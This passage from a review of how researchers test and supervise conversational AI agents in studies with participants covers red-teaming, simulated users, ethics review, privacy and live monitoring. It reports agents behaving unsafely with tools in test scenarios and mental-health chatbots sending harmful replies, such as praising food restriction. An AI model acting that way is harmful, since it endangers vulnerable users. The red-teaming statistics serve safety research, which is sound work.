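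In about 8,700 conversations with 12 models, the agents behaved unsafely 62% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 49% to 71%. An updated version of the paper adds two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 at 47% and DeepSeek's R1 at 35%. These figures don't predict how a current agent would behave in an ordinary experiment, because the models are old and the scenarios were meant to be dangerous.

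Agents were more likely to cause trouble with their tools than to write something offensive, so a test of an agent with tools has to check what it does as well as what it writes. In scenarios adapted from two of three older collections of attacks, GPT-4 Turbo also failed more often when a malicious user could continue the conversation than when the user sent only one message.

Experts checked the scoring of 100 conversations and found it 90% accurate. That is good for an automatic scorer, but at the same accuracy about 30 of the 300 verdicts in the immigration test would be wrong, and the pass mark allows only three minor failures.

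Well-meaning simulated users in HAICOSYSTEM often helped the agents avoid mistakes by supplying information when asked. Real people may be less obliging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 models behaved as customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. On an index of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76 out of 100, while people compared with one another scored about 93. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

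The mismatch is also larger for some groups than for others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026, *Lost in Simulation*) ran similar tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The failures that simulated users revealed also differed from those that people encountered. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user, so running the immigration test with two different models as participants would be an easy precaution.

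*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favor of simulation. It tested five AI interviewers on simulated participants and on 450 people, with three interview topics. Across 12 measures, including some of participants' experience, the simulated and human results had an average correlation of 0.86. Researchers could reasonably use such a simulation to choose between two prompts. But a high correlation does not mean that failures are equally common in both settings, so it can't show that the chosen prompt is safe enough.

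Ivey and colleagues also left out hostile participants and those with mental or physical impairments, because such cases are complex, high-stakes and relatively rare. These are the most important participants to include in a safety test. Some newer simulations try to fill part of this gap. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) notes that most simulated patients readily disclose clinical information when asked, and presents 127 scenarios to test whether an agent can get information from more guarded patients.

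A simulation can also produce results that are hard to believe. Steenstra and colleagues compared chatbots with a US government booklet about drinking, which simulated patients "read" in installments. The booklet led to 489 adverse outcomes, more than any of the ordinary chatbots. It seems unlikely that a standard booklet does more harm than Character.AI's "Psychologist", which was also tested. A language model generated the events in each patient's life between sessions, so the numbers may partly reflect the model's assumptions about people who get no conversation. The comparison of the two GPT-5 prompts is open to the same doubt. *SimAI* (2026), which also uses simulated patients, acknowledges that its safety findings depend on the simulator being valid.

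Steenstra and colleagues checked that their method could detect a bad therapist by telling one model to shame its patients and never show empathy. Every patient dropped out after the first session. These patients had fewer recorded self-harm crises than the other models' patients, probably because they left before reaching that point. A researcher who counts only crises during a chat could therefore judge this model the safest. In the immigration test, early departures should count as a warning sign.

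### How instructions shape what testers find

The instructions given to testers influence the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others ran to hundreds of words with detailed categories of harm.

To measure the effect, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. A language model turned each set into 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

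| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad / intermediate / very specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

These differences are modest, but they matter when a researcher compares a failure rate with a fixed pass mark. Typical variation between kinds of harm also changed the odds that an attack succeeded by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the variation between target models (1.31). For psychological harm, the most relevant kind for most experiments with people, attacks succeeded most often when the instructions named a very specific harm.

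The figures for examples and definitions are less certain than the rest because those features came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. In addition, the testers were models, and people may respond differently to the same wording. Researchers still need to define harm, because scorers can't work without definitions. They could give examples to the testers and definitions to the scorers, or write two quite different sets of instructions and check whether testers find the same faults with both.

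### When testing only reassures

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, what it should look for or what anyone should report afterward. Testers with little time sometimes kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. The organizers of only three of the six exercises published specific examples of harmful behavior, and none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. They argue that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", visible precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them.

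If a researcher says only that the team "red-teamed the agent", an ethics board can't tell how thorough the testing was. The team might have held and scored 300 conversations, or spent an afternoon typing insults.

But Feffer, Sinha and colleagues want to keep the practice. In each of the six exercises, testers found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues propose a list of questions for organizers to answer, such as which version of the model is under test, how much risk is acceptable and who is responsible for fixing the faults. A researcher with one agent and one protocol can answer these questions far more precisely than a company with a general-purpose chatbot. Feffer, Qian and colleagues add that organizers should disclose or at least describe the instructions, because a success rate is impossible to interpret without them.

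The criticism applies much more to tests that find no faults than to tests that find some. If a tester gets the agent to mock someone's accent, the researcher has a real fault to fix, however casual the test was. If nobody finds anything, the agent may be good, the tester may have been too timid, or the list of harms may have left out accents. Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed."

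### What published studies report

Some researchers describe such testing in studies with real participants. The clearest example is *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), who work for Woebot Health, which makes a mental-health chatbot. In a two-week trial in 2023, 81 people used a version that generated text and 79 used one that followed fixed rules. The trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a plan or intent to do so, and its safety plan included guidelines for stopping.

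Before their trial, Campellone and colleagues had testers play 42 characters, each with a name, age, mental-health history, life situation, current mood and three negative thoughts. The testers saw no violations of the agent's rules. The researchers describe the characters well, but they don't report how many replies the testers read or what result would have counted as a pass. Even if each character had a separate conversation, finding no violations in 42 conversations would be compatible with violations in 7% of conversations.

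Most other accounts are less detailed or cover only part of the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports three small pilots, after which the researchers changed the instructions and addressed participants as "you" in the medical scenarios. They used the pilots to improve the interface and instructions, not to try to provoke harm. Anthis and colleagues rewrote their agents' prompts before the budget debates, and Kian and colleagues tested their moderator on more than 200 invented replies. None of these accounts describes a rehearsal in which a colleague sends a false alert or quits halfway to see whether the debriefing arrives.

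Campellone and colleagues also had two team members read each of the 2,207 generated replies after the trial, which few others have done. The readers again found no violations, but they considered four replies undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a participant who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they were "hungover". The agent replied that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories." The rules prohibited medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions, so this reply counted as a pass.

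## Ethics review and live supervision of open-ended conversations

In most studies, an ethics board can read everything a participant will read. Researchers submit the questionnaire, the consent form, any confederate's script and the debriefing, and the board approves those words. It can't do this for a live agent, whose replies don't exist yet. It can still review what shapes the replies, along with the plan for bad ones:

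- the system prompt, including anything the software adds for each participant
- the exact model version, its settings and any content filter
- the results of adversarial testing, with the pass mark and the number of attempts
- the kinds of reply that count as failures
- who watches the conversations, what they do about a failure, and when they stop the study

An ethics board may be unable to read an agent's full prompt before an experiment, because participants may supply part of it. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2026) describes a chat tool that researchers can embed in an online survey, and shows how to rebuild two published experiments with it. In one, about US support for Ukraine, the agent used one of two long prompts, which a board could read in full. In the other, the software inserted each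 participant's favorite conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it into the prompt, so a board could approve only the template.

Researchers can sometimes check the inserted text themselves. *Private Yet Social* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested WellnessBot, a GPT-4 chatbot for people recovering from eating disorders. Each participant wrote a plan with goals, warning signs and coping strategies, which the chatbot drew on in its replies. Two researchers read every plan before the chats began and had one participant remove a weight-loss goal. This was feasible with 26 participants and a day available for review, but would be much harder if the chat started seconds after participants finished writing.

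Under US rules, researchers need the review board's approval before changing an approved study, unless the change removes an immediate danger to participants. They can therefore pause an abusive agent without waiting for approval, but they can't rewrite its prompt to make it more persuasive until the board agrees. Researchers can plan for some changes in the protocol, for example by naming a replacement in case the provider retires the model and listing the tests the replacement would have to pass.

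### Minimal risk and exempt research

The US rules, known as the Common Rule, apply to research on people that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates (Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2021). A company that tests its own chatbot without federal money may fall outside them.

If a study poses no more than minimal risk and belongs to one of several listed categories, one experienced member of the ethics board can review it instead of the whole board. Whether the risk is minimal depends on both the probability and the size of the expected harm. A very small chance that an agent will insult someone could qualify as minimal risk, while the same chance that it will encourage suicide might not.

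One exemption from most of the rules covers "benign behavioral interventions", which the Social Security Administration's version of the rule defines as brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think that participants will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing. *A Guidance and Educational Tool for Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2017), by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, adds that participants must be adults and that the intervention must be brief, though data collection can take longer. The committee explains that the exemption is for research where a board's review would add little protection, because harm is unlikely and participants agree beforehand.

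A ten-minute chat about charities might qualify, but the seven-day scam study by Gressel and colleagues would be hard to call brief. Even in a short chat, a researcher can vouch for the prompt but not for every reply. The condition about offense also discourages thorough testing, because a team that finds insults in 0.5% of its agent's conversations can no longer claim it has no reason to expect offense. Boards should therefore treat missing tests as grounds for a review. The committee's reasoning supports this, since a board that asks about testing and staffing could add real protection.

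Exempt studies that record who said what may still need a "limited" review, which covers privacy and confidentiality but not what an agent might write.

Deception does not always rule out the exemption. A handout from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2019) gives an example in which participants are told that the study involves deception and agree to take part. The researchers then randomly assign them to one of two common tipping policies. A study in which an agent poses as a person might qualify on similar terms if the conversation were brief and harmless. The Zurich experiment could not have qualified this way, because the forum's users had not agreed to take part.

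### Whether daily life is a fair comparison

Many participants already use chatbots, so a researcher could argue that an agent exposes them to nothing new and therefore meets the definition of minimal risk. This is a good argument when an ordinary assistant discusses an ordinary topic. Someone who already asks a chatbot for recipes takes little extra risk by discussing charities with the same model in a study.

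However, the baseline of everyday chatbot use carries its own risks. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* cites an estimate that 1.2 million chatbot users a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent. Choi and colleagues note that the US National Eating Disorders Association shut down its support chatbot in 2023 after it gave users advice on dieting and weight loss. Insults and scams are also common online, but few ethics boards would approve exposing participants to them just because they are common.

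Companies generally train the assistants people use at home to be helpful and polite, but a researcher may instruct a study's agent to provoke participants or change their minds. The researcher also chooses the topic, which people choose for themselves at home, and payment gives participants a reason to stay in a conversation they might otherwise leave.

The rules do not specify whose daily life to use as the standard when judging risk. Choi and colleagues point out that advice to track food and exercise is harmless or helpful for most people, but can reinforce the obsessions of someone with an eating disorder. A board that considers only the average adult would miss this risk.

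A researcher who argues that a study's conversations are no riskier than those people have with assistants in daily life could test this by running the same pilot conversations with the study's agent and with an ordinary assistant. If the study's agent fails more often, the argument doesn't cover the additional failures. With 300 conversations each, though, only a large difference would be clear.

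### What researchers do and what guidance covers

*I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool* (Kapania, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, and interviewed 16 in October and November 2023. The researchers were already worried about harmful output, privacy and excessive trust, but they rarely addressed these problems fully in their own projects. They felt they had little control over models built by companies, lacked established practices to follow, and had more pressing priorities.

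The study covers all uses of language models in research, including help with writing papers, so it is only indirect evidence about live agents. It is also three years old. Researchers can reasonably treat a model as a productivity tool when it edits a draft, but not when it talks to participants.

More recent reports still often leave out supervision. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) reviews 49 papers on healthcare agents and finds that about 86% had no point where a person could step in and no documented way to escalate a problem. Only about 4% fully described a way to recover from errors. Many such papers present software rather than trials, so the figures do not show how many participants went unsupervised.

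Kapania and colleagues describe policies from two computing associations that require authors to disclose or explain their use of AI in writing papers. These policies don't help an ethics board decide how much testing an agent needs. SACHRP's advice dates from 2017, before such agents existed.

Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, cite the American Psychological Association's guidelines on AI in therapy as an example of emerging good practice. But they consider it unresolved whether the developer, the clinician or the institution is responsible when a chatbot gives harmful advice or fails to prevent a crisis. Researchers can use the protocol to name the person who must act, though this doesn't settle the legal question.

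Bermudez Schettino and colleagues advise researchers to test the prompt with adversarial messages, review conversations while the study is running, and prepare a debriefing with support contacts for sensitive topics. They leave each team to decide how many messages to try and how quickly to review the conversations.

### What participants confide and where it goes

People may tell a chatbot things they would keep from a person. Tulbure and colleagues gave students a chatbot to use between weekly group-therapy sessions, and some found it easier to be open with the chatbot than with the group. *Micro-narratives* (Skeggs, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study in which children told a chatbot stories they had never told their parents. So a researcher who asks only about taxes could still collect details of a participant's illness or divorce.

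Simple Chat stores a message containing such a detail in a database exactly as the participant typed it, writes the text to a server log, and sends it to the model's provider. The message also appears in every file the researchers export. This table condenses the checklist from Bermudez Schettino and colleagues.

| Matter | What Simple Chat does | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Sends it the messages, the system prompt and links to images | Sign a data agreement, preferably with no storage and no training on the text |
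| Participant IDs | Copies them from the web address into every export | Use pseudonyms and keep the key elsewhere |
| Images | Keeps them, although the provider's link expires after an hour | Turn uploads off unless the study needs them |
| Deletion | Never deletes conversations automatically | Set a date, then delete them from the database and backups |
| Consent | Shows no consent page | Obtain consent in the survey before the chat |
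| Harmful replies | Has no content filter of its own | Test, review and, if necessary, add outside monitoring |

For sensitive topics, they recommend running a model with downloadable weights on the institution's own computers, so that no outside company receives the text. But switching models means repeating the safety tests. Their sample consent form has blanks for the provider's name and how long it may keep the messages. It also asks participants not to enter names or contact details, though participants may forget this once they are upset.

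A conversation can identify someone even after names are removed. OpenAI received the WellnessBot conversations together with each participant's age, gender, occupation, type of eating disorder and recovery plan. Choi and colleagues told participants this beforehand, and that OpenAI's policy ruled out training on the data. Still, an acquaintance reading the conversations might recognize a participant from her job, her illness and an argument with her mother.

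Encrypting stored conversations gives participants only limited protection. Tulbure and colleagues encrypted each student's conversations with a separate key but kept the keys on the server. Encrypting stored text also doesn't hide it from the model's provider, which must receive it in readable form to generate a reply.

Participants' preferences are an unreliable guide to what needs protecting. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people to rate 12 imaginary studies each. Anonymization and explicit consent made people more willing to take part, while longer storage and wider access to the data made them less willing. Surprisingly, people were no less willing when a company managed the model than when a federal body did, and were more willing when the data would train or personalize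 a model.

Alzughbi and colleagues conclude that ethics boards should insist on safeguards even where participants seem unconcerned. This is reasonable, given the evidence they cite that users often know little about how companies use conversations for training. Respondents also risk nothing by agreeing to a one-paragraph scenario, whereas a real participant may regret a disclosure months later.

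Privacy can conflict with safety, since staff can't respond to a message they never see. The consent form should therefore state who reads the conversations, how soon, and what would lead staff to contact someone.

### An alert during a live session

In the study discussed earlier, 300 adults chat with an agent that disagrees with them about immigration. One participant, whose brother was deported, writes, "I don't want to be here anymore." This could mean that the participant wants to leave the study, leave the country or die.

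**Detection.** The participant could press a help button, but someone in despair may not. Staff could also read the conversations live. If a session lasts 15 minutes and has 20 replies, a supervisor who needs ten seconds per reply can follow about four sessions at a time, and would need almost 19 hours without a break to cover all 300 sessions.

Software can monitor more conversations than people can. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coach that people used between therapy sessions. A separate evaluator checks every conversation as it happens, and the response depends on the level of risk. Clinicians design the safety rules and later review conversations flagged by automated scores. This account comes from the system's operators, but the same division of labor between software and clinicians would suit an experiment.

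A check that runs alongside the conversation may still be too late to stop a bad reply, because many chat tools stream text, showing participants the beginning of a reply before the model has generated the end. In tests of Simple Chat, the first characters appeared after a median of 0.6 to 2.0 seconds with streaming and 1.3 to 3.1 seconds without it. Turning streaming off allows the whole reply to be checked before participants see any of it, but typically delays the first characters by about a second, plus the time for the check.

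The alert goes to a supervisor on duty, who needs to see the whole conversation to decide how to respond. If the participant has just complained about the length of the survey, it is probably a false alarm. If they have been writing about their brother, the supervisor should assume the message may be about suicide and ask the participant. The supervisor also needs authority to act without first finding the lead researcher.

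If a participant becomes distressed while an agent is arguing with them about immigration, the agent should stop immediately. Deliberate Lab lets a researcher pause a single agent. In Simple Chat, deactivating a project closes the chat for everyone, which is useful if the prompt is faulty but excessive if only one person is distressed. A chat that suddenly freezes could feel like rejection, so the participant should see a message that a staff member is joining.

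Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes Therabot, a therapy chatbot that responded to signs of suicidal thinking with an on-screen button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. The button is available at any hour, but the person in crisis has to decide to use it. Staff may have no way to reach an online participant they know only by a pseudonym, although Skeggs and colleagues could send messages through the recruitment site. For riskier studies, researchers can collect a phone number and location, store them separately from the conversations, and explain in the consent form when they would use them.

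When a participant becomes distressed, the supervisor records what the participant and the agent wrote, when staff saw it, how staff responded and how the participant was afterward. It may be unclear whether the agent caused the distress. For example, a participant may already have been grieving over a brother, but the agent may have made the grief worse by citing statistics on deportation. Staff should record the event anyway and let the ethics board judge the cause. The Common Rule requires institutions to have written procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that put participants or others at risk.

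If an agent keeps arguing after a participant mentions not wanting to be here, other sessions may have the same fault because they share a prompt. The researchers should pause all sessions until they understand what happened.

A numerical stop rule can catch less dramatic problems. For example, a study might stop if at least two of the first 50 participants receive a severely harmful reply. This rule would stop the study about 9% of the time if the agent sends such replies to 1% of participants, and about 72% of the time if it sends them to 5%. An agent that would harm 15 of 300 participants could still pass this first check, so the researchers would need to check again later.

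### What happened in supervised trials

Four research teams describe their supervision in enough detail to compare. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on Therabot. Choi and colleagues monitored WellnessBot, and Tulbure and colleagues ran the group-therapy pilot. Skeggs and colleagues used a chatbot to help young people in Britain describe difficult experiences on social media.

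| Study | Participants | Supervision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 26 women with eating disorders, for 10 days | Two researchers checked conversations daily | No life-threatening replies, but other harmful ones |
| Heinz and colleagues | 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, for 8 weeks | Staff checked every reply after Therabot had sent it | 15 interventions over safety concerns and 13 corrections of replies |
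| Tulbure and colleagues | 19 students with milder symptoms, for up to 34 days | Therapists could review shared or flagged conversations | No flags and no adverse events |
| Skeggs and colleagues, pilots | 130 people aged 18 to 20, telling hypothetical stories | A psychologist saw all data within two hours | No concerning disclosures |
| Skeggs and colleagues, main study | 254 people aged 18 to 20, describing real experiences | Researchers monitored responses throughout data collection | No responses suggesting a risk of self-harm or suicide |

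WellnessBot sent 1,668 messages in ten days, or about 167 a day, which two people can easily read. The weakness was that Choi and colleagues would intervene at once only if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or endangered someone's life. The chatbot did neither, but it praised participants for restricting food, drew attention to low-calorie options, and presented "extreme hunger", which can follow severe food restriction, as a coping strategy.

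The researchers left such replies uncorrected until the final interviews to see how participants would judge them without help. An introductory session had urged participants to question what the chatbot wrote, but none of them reported any harm. This finding is valuable because it shows that a warning may not be enough, but people with a serious illness went without a correction for up to ten days. The researchers could have asked each person about a bad reply the next day, to learn whether they had noticed it, and then corrected it.

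The trigger for intervening was also based on what the chatbot wrote, but the more urgent message may come from the participant. One woman told WellnessBot that her desire to die had grown stronger the day before. It reasonably suggested a counseling center or a crisis hotline, but a supervisor would want to know about her message regardless of the reply.

Staff in the Therabot trial stepped in 28 times. Fifteen of these interventions were for safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and would have been needed even if the agent had made no mistakes. The other 13 were to correct inappropriate replies, including medical advice. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* explains that staff contacted participants to correct these replies.

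Participants sent an average of 260 messages each. If Therabot answered each message once, the 13 corrections amount to roughly one in 2,000 replies. This rate is low for unscripted conversations with people who are ill, but the number of corrections depends on what staff considered inappropriate, and staff in another trial might not have noticed a calorie tip that worried Choi and colleagues.

Supervision also has to cover the hours when participants write. Dartmouth reports that use of Therabot rose at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night, and Michael Heinz, who led the trial, says staff may have to intervene "possibly right away". A team that works from nine to five leaves two-thirds of the day uncovered. Researchers running a single-session experiment can open the chat only when someone is on duty, but in a longer study, closing it at night would take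 away support when some participants most want it.

### Why "no adverse events" is weak evidence

Tulbure and colleagues report no adverse events in their pilot with 19 students, but that result is still compatible with harm to about 15% of such students. The participants were also at unusually low risk, because the researchers had excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts or a current psychiatric disorder, or who took psychiatric medication.

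The therapists may not have seen much of what the students wrote. The 17 students who finished the program had about 74 conversations with the chatbot in total. They shared about 31 of these, and 26 of those came from one student. The software was also supposed to flag mentions of self-harm or abuse, and students could flag anything inappropriate. But students can only flag a bad reply if they recognize it as bad, which the WellnessBot participants did not. One student used the chatbot during "sort of a panic attack" and found it calming. A bad reply at such a moment could do harm, though the episode itself may not count as an adverse event.

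Tulbure and colleagues write that the Therabot trial also had no adverse events, although its staff intervened 28 times. Both may be true if a suicidal thought in someone with depression counts as a symptom of the illness rather than a harm from the study. Reports should therefore state what counted as an adverse event, who looked for one, and how often staff intervened.

The main study by Skeggs and colleagues is more reassuring because it was larger. None of its 254 participants showed signs of suicide risk or self-harm, so the true rate among similar people is probably below about 1.2%. But this result covers only what participants disclosed, and subtler problems could have gone unnoticed. In an earlier pilot, someone wrote that an experience had made them feel "sad and lazy", and the chatbot's version added that they felt they weren't living up to their potential. A supervisor looking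 for signs of suicide risk would have no reason to stop that sentence, but it could hurt someone who was already discouraged.

### The limits of reading afterward

A supervisor who reads the log once a day sees the average message about 12 hours late. By then the participant has read any harmful reply and may have acted on it. Even the two-hour review limit in the pilots by Skeggs and colleagues was much longer than the first pilot's 20-minute session, so the psychologist could offer help afterward but not interrupt the conversation.

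Reading transcripts afterward is still useful in studies that last several days, because staff can correct a reply, contact the participant and fix the prompt before the next conversation. If all 300 people take part in one afternoon, though, staff who check daily will find a fault only after everyone has left.

Researchers can avoid some of this delay by keeping the riskiest content out of the live conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms but gives no individual medical advice. A primary care physician reviews its assessment afterward. In a coaching experiment, an agent could likewise ask questions live and give feedback only after a staff member had approved it. Its questions could still upset someone, and this design wouldn't suit a study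 of how people react to an agent's arguments in the moment.
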